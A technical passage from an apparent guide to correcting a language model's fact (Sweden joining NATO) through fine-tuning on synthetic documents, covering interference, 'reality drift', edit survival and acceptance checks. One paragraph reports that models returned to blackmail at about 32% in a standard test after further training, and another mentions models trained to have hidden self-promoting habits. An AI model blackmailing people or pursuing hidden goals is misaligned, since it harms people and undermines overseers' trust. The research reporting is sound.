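|---|---|---|---|
| All | Known and unknown | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | Known and unknown | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | Known and unknown | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All | Known only | None to learn | 95.8% |

The last row shows that fine-tuning itself did little harm. The loss came from learning new facts, and it stopped growing once the model had learned them. Training only the attention weights avoided most of the loss, but the model then learned almost nothing new, so this method is useless for correcting a fact.

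Self-distillation is a better option for an editor. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a frozen copy, and then trained on all the facts with a penalty whenever the model's next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on the other known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing weight changes or using LoRA left that accuracy between 78% and 84%. This fits Awasthi and colleagues' result that small weight changes can alter many outputs.

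The new facts seem to interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. When the researchers taught a model that Bergadena, an invented city with a plausible name, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" in place of names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts, so it had not run out of capacity. The result also counts against the idea that training on unknown facts simply teaches a model to guess, since that should happen with codes too.

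One correction is far less to learn than 8,000 facts, so the loss should be much smaller. But a model has already learned many facts about Sweden, Finland and NATO, and the experiments suggest that interference is worst for names like these.

### Telling real things from invented ones

Synthetic documents can also weaken a model's sense of which things exist. Sutradhar and Roger tested 25 Qwen3-8B models, each fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They asked whether something was real or fictional, supplied the start of the reply, "It is", and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

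p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

They used 24 pairs of real and invented things, such as the mineral olivine and the invented mineral orrenite. Reality separation is the average p(real) for the real things minus the average for the invented ones.

| Model | p(real), real things | p(real), invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| After SDF on one false fact (average of 25) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

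The models had become much more willing to accept invented things as real, though none of the invented names came from the training documents. They had not begun to doubt real things. Famous fiction such as Hogwarts was less affected, with separation falling from 0.992 to 0.925. Scores on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

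Sutradhar and Roger took this test from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026), which calls the loss "reality drift". In that paper's main experiments, the documents described AI models with hidden habits, such as promoting themselves, and the drift was larger. The probability Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55% after training on those documents.

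They also implanted five false facts in the same model and measured two other kinds of damage, to general ability and to decisiveness. General ability is the average score across tests of knowledge, following instructions and using software tools. Decisiveness is how consistently the model prefers one thing to another, from 0 for random choices to 100 for always making the same choice.

| Training | Belief in the false facts | Reality separation | General ability | Decisiveness |
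|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the chat model | 92.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

Nutter and colleagues' remedy is grafting, in which they trained the LoRA on the base model and added the resulting weight change to the finished chat model. A base model has only learned to continue text, and its developers turn it into a chat model by training it to hold conversations. The third row of the table shows that stopping ordinary SDF at about the same level of belief did not give the same protection. In tests on the OLMo 3 models, only a LoRA trained before the conversational stage had this advantage.

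The masked marker that Slocum and colleagues put at the start of their documents helps too. In one of Nutter's models, it cut the average p(real) of invented things from 59% to 28%. It also weakened the trained behaviour by about 13 points on a 100-point scale across four models.

The NATO correction concerns real countries, but a language model asked to write 2,000 varied documents will probably invent officials, think tanks and reports. Slocum and colleagues found that removing invented people and institutions did not weaken what the model learned, so the editor can forbid them. Doing so may also limit the drift.

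### Whether the correction survives later training

Developers often fine-tune a model again for a new task. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues studied how this affects earlier edits, comparing 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. They made the edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, mainly common-sense questions. The table gives the share of ZsRE edits that worked before and after this fine-tuning. DoRA is a variant of LoRA.

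| Edits | Model | Before later training | After LoRA or DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with MEMIT | GPT-J | 99% | 89–90% | 98% |
| 100 with MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| 100 with MEMIT | Llama 2 7B | 86% | 72–76% | 23% |
| 1,000 with AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 99% | 82–85% | 99% |
| 1,000 with AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| 1,000 with AlphaEdit | Llama 2 7B | 93% | 50–52% | 24% |

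Most edits weakened, but the amount varied too much between models for a single rate of loss to be meaningful. Full fine-tuning erased most edits in Llama 2 and almost none in GPT-J. Edits to common words such as "English" and "piano" tended to last, while those to rare names tended to disappear, so an edit to "Sweden" may be somewhat more likely to last.

None of these edits came from plain fine-tuning. The nearest case is MEND, which alters a fine-tuning gradient. After 1,000 MEND edits, later training with DoRA lowered edit success by about 18 points in each of four models, such as from 82% to 63% in Llama 3.1 8B. In earlier evidence on fine-tuning itself, the gains that Chang and colleagues measured also faded as training continued on other text.

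Facts learned from many documents may last longer. Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents mixed with web text, then on 200,000 ordinary examples of instructions, science and programming. The final model still gave the things invented in the documents an average probability of about 95% of being real, compared with 53% for a model that had not seen the documents. The documents were also meant to instil concern for animals, which lasted less well. The final model scored 46 out of 100 on this, compared with 66 when the documents came last in training and 29 without them.

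Other researchers had trained a much larger model, a Nemotron with 120 billion parameters, on documents about good conduct, after which it never resorted to blackmail in a standard test. Further training undid most of this effect, bringing the blackmail rate back to about 32%. When Nutter and colleagues instead added the weight change from the documents after the further training, the rate was close to zero. An editor can do the same with a correction by keeping it as a separate LoRA and adding it again after each new round of training. The tests still have to be repeated, because the LoRA then acts on different weights.

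### Bringing the old answer back

When later training removes an edit, the old answer does not always return. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, an edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". In another, the original answer, "India", returned. Someone who checks only whether the old answer "Finland" has returned could therefore miss a different wrong answer, such as "North Macedonia".

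Training on the old answer threatens the correction more directly, as could happen if the next training set includes news articles from 2023. The toy model needed about 11,000 steps to bring the trained wording to a margin of +7. Steps toward "Finland" would start at full size, because the model now gives that answer almost no probability, and about 80 of them would make the two answers equally likely again. From a margin of +3, it would take about 40. Thousands of extra repetitions of the corrected sentence therefore give very little protection against contrary text.

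A change of wording may reveal old knowledge. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) studied eight methods for making a model forget dangerous biology. The models did much worse on the original test questions, but considerably better on differently worded questions about the same topics, so the methods had suppressed answers to particular phrasings more than the underlying knowledge. These methods remove answers rather than replace them, but a correction that works for only a few wordings could likewise leave "Finland" in place.

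A prompt can also bring the old answer back by stating it as fact. The unedited Qwen3-8B acted on 30% of the false facts that Sutradhar and Roger placed in its prompt, usually citing the prompt as its source. If a prompt stating that Finland is the newest member has a similar effect on the edited model, the correction may be no weaker than the model's other knowledge.

### Checks before accepting the NATO correction

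Like the earlier tests, these checks need the unedited model's results as a baseline. The limits in the last column are judgements, not established standards.

| Check | Method | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | 100 prompts that call for a country but have nothing to do with NATO, such as "The country that exports the most coffee is" | "Sweden" becomes the top answer where it was not before |
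| Known facts | 500 questions that the unedited model always answers correctly | Clearly more errors than in a control run |
| Nearby facts | Multiple-choice questions at increasing distance from NATO | Accuracy falls close to the subject |
| Sense of reality | 24 pairs of real and invented things, none from the training text | Average p(real) of the invented things rises above 0.1 |
| Later training | The next planned round of fine-tuning, applied to a copy | More than a tenth of paraphrases lose the answer "Sweden" |
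| Contrary training | A few dozen steps on articles from 2023, applied to another copy | "Finland" returns much faster than an old answer does for a comparable fact |

To test nearby facts, the editor can use Rinberg and colleagues' method, which finds the Wikipedia articles closest to a subject and has a language model write questions about each. In their tests, accuracy fell most on topics close to the removed one and less on more distant topics. Earlier studies that relied on a general knowledge test had reported little damage from the same removal methods.

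The control for known facts is a copy of the model fine-tuned for the same number of steps on the ordinary web pages alone. It shows how many errors come from fine-tuning itself. Suppose the control gets 5 of the 500 questions wrong and the corrected model gets 15 different ones wrong. If the two runs were equally harmful, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

The editor should reject the correction given that result. A difference of 10 in 500 is 2% of the facts the model reliably knew, so correcting one answer about NATO could introduce thousands of errors. A clear fall in reality separation is also a reason to reject the correction, because a model that accepts invented names will mislead users on any subject. Failing either of the last two checks is less serious, because the editor can add the correction again after later training.

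After a rejection, the editor can try fewer documents, the self-distillation penalty or grafting, then repeat the checks. If no version passes, it is better to discard the LoRA and put the sentence about Sweden in the prompt. In Sun and colleagues' tests, surprising texts caused much less priming when placed in the prompt than when used for training.
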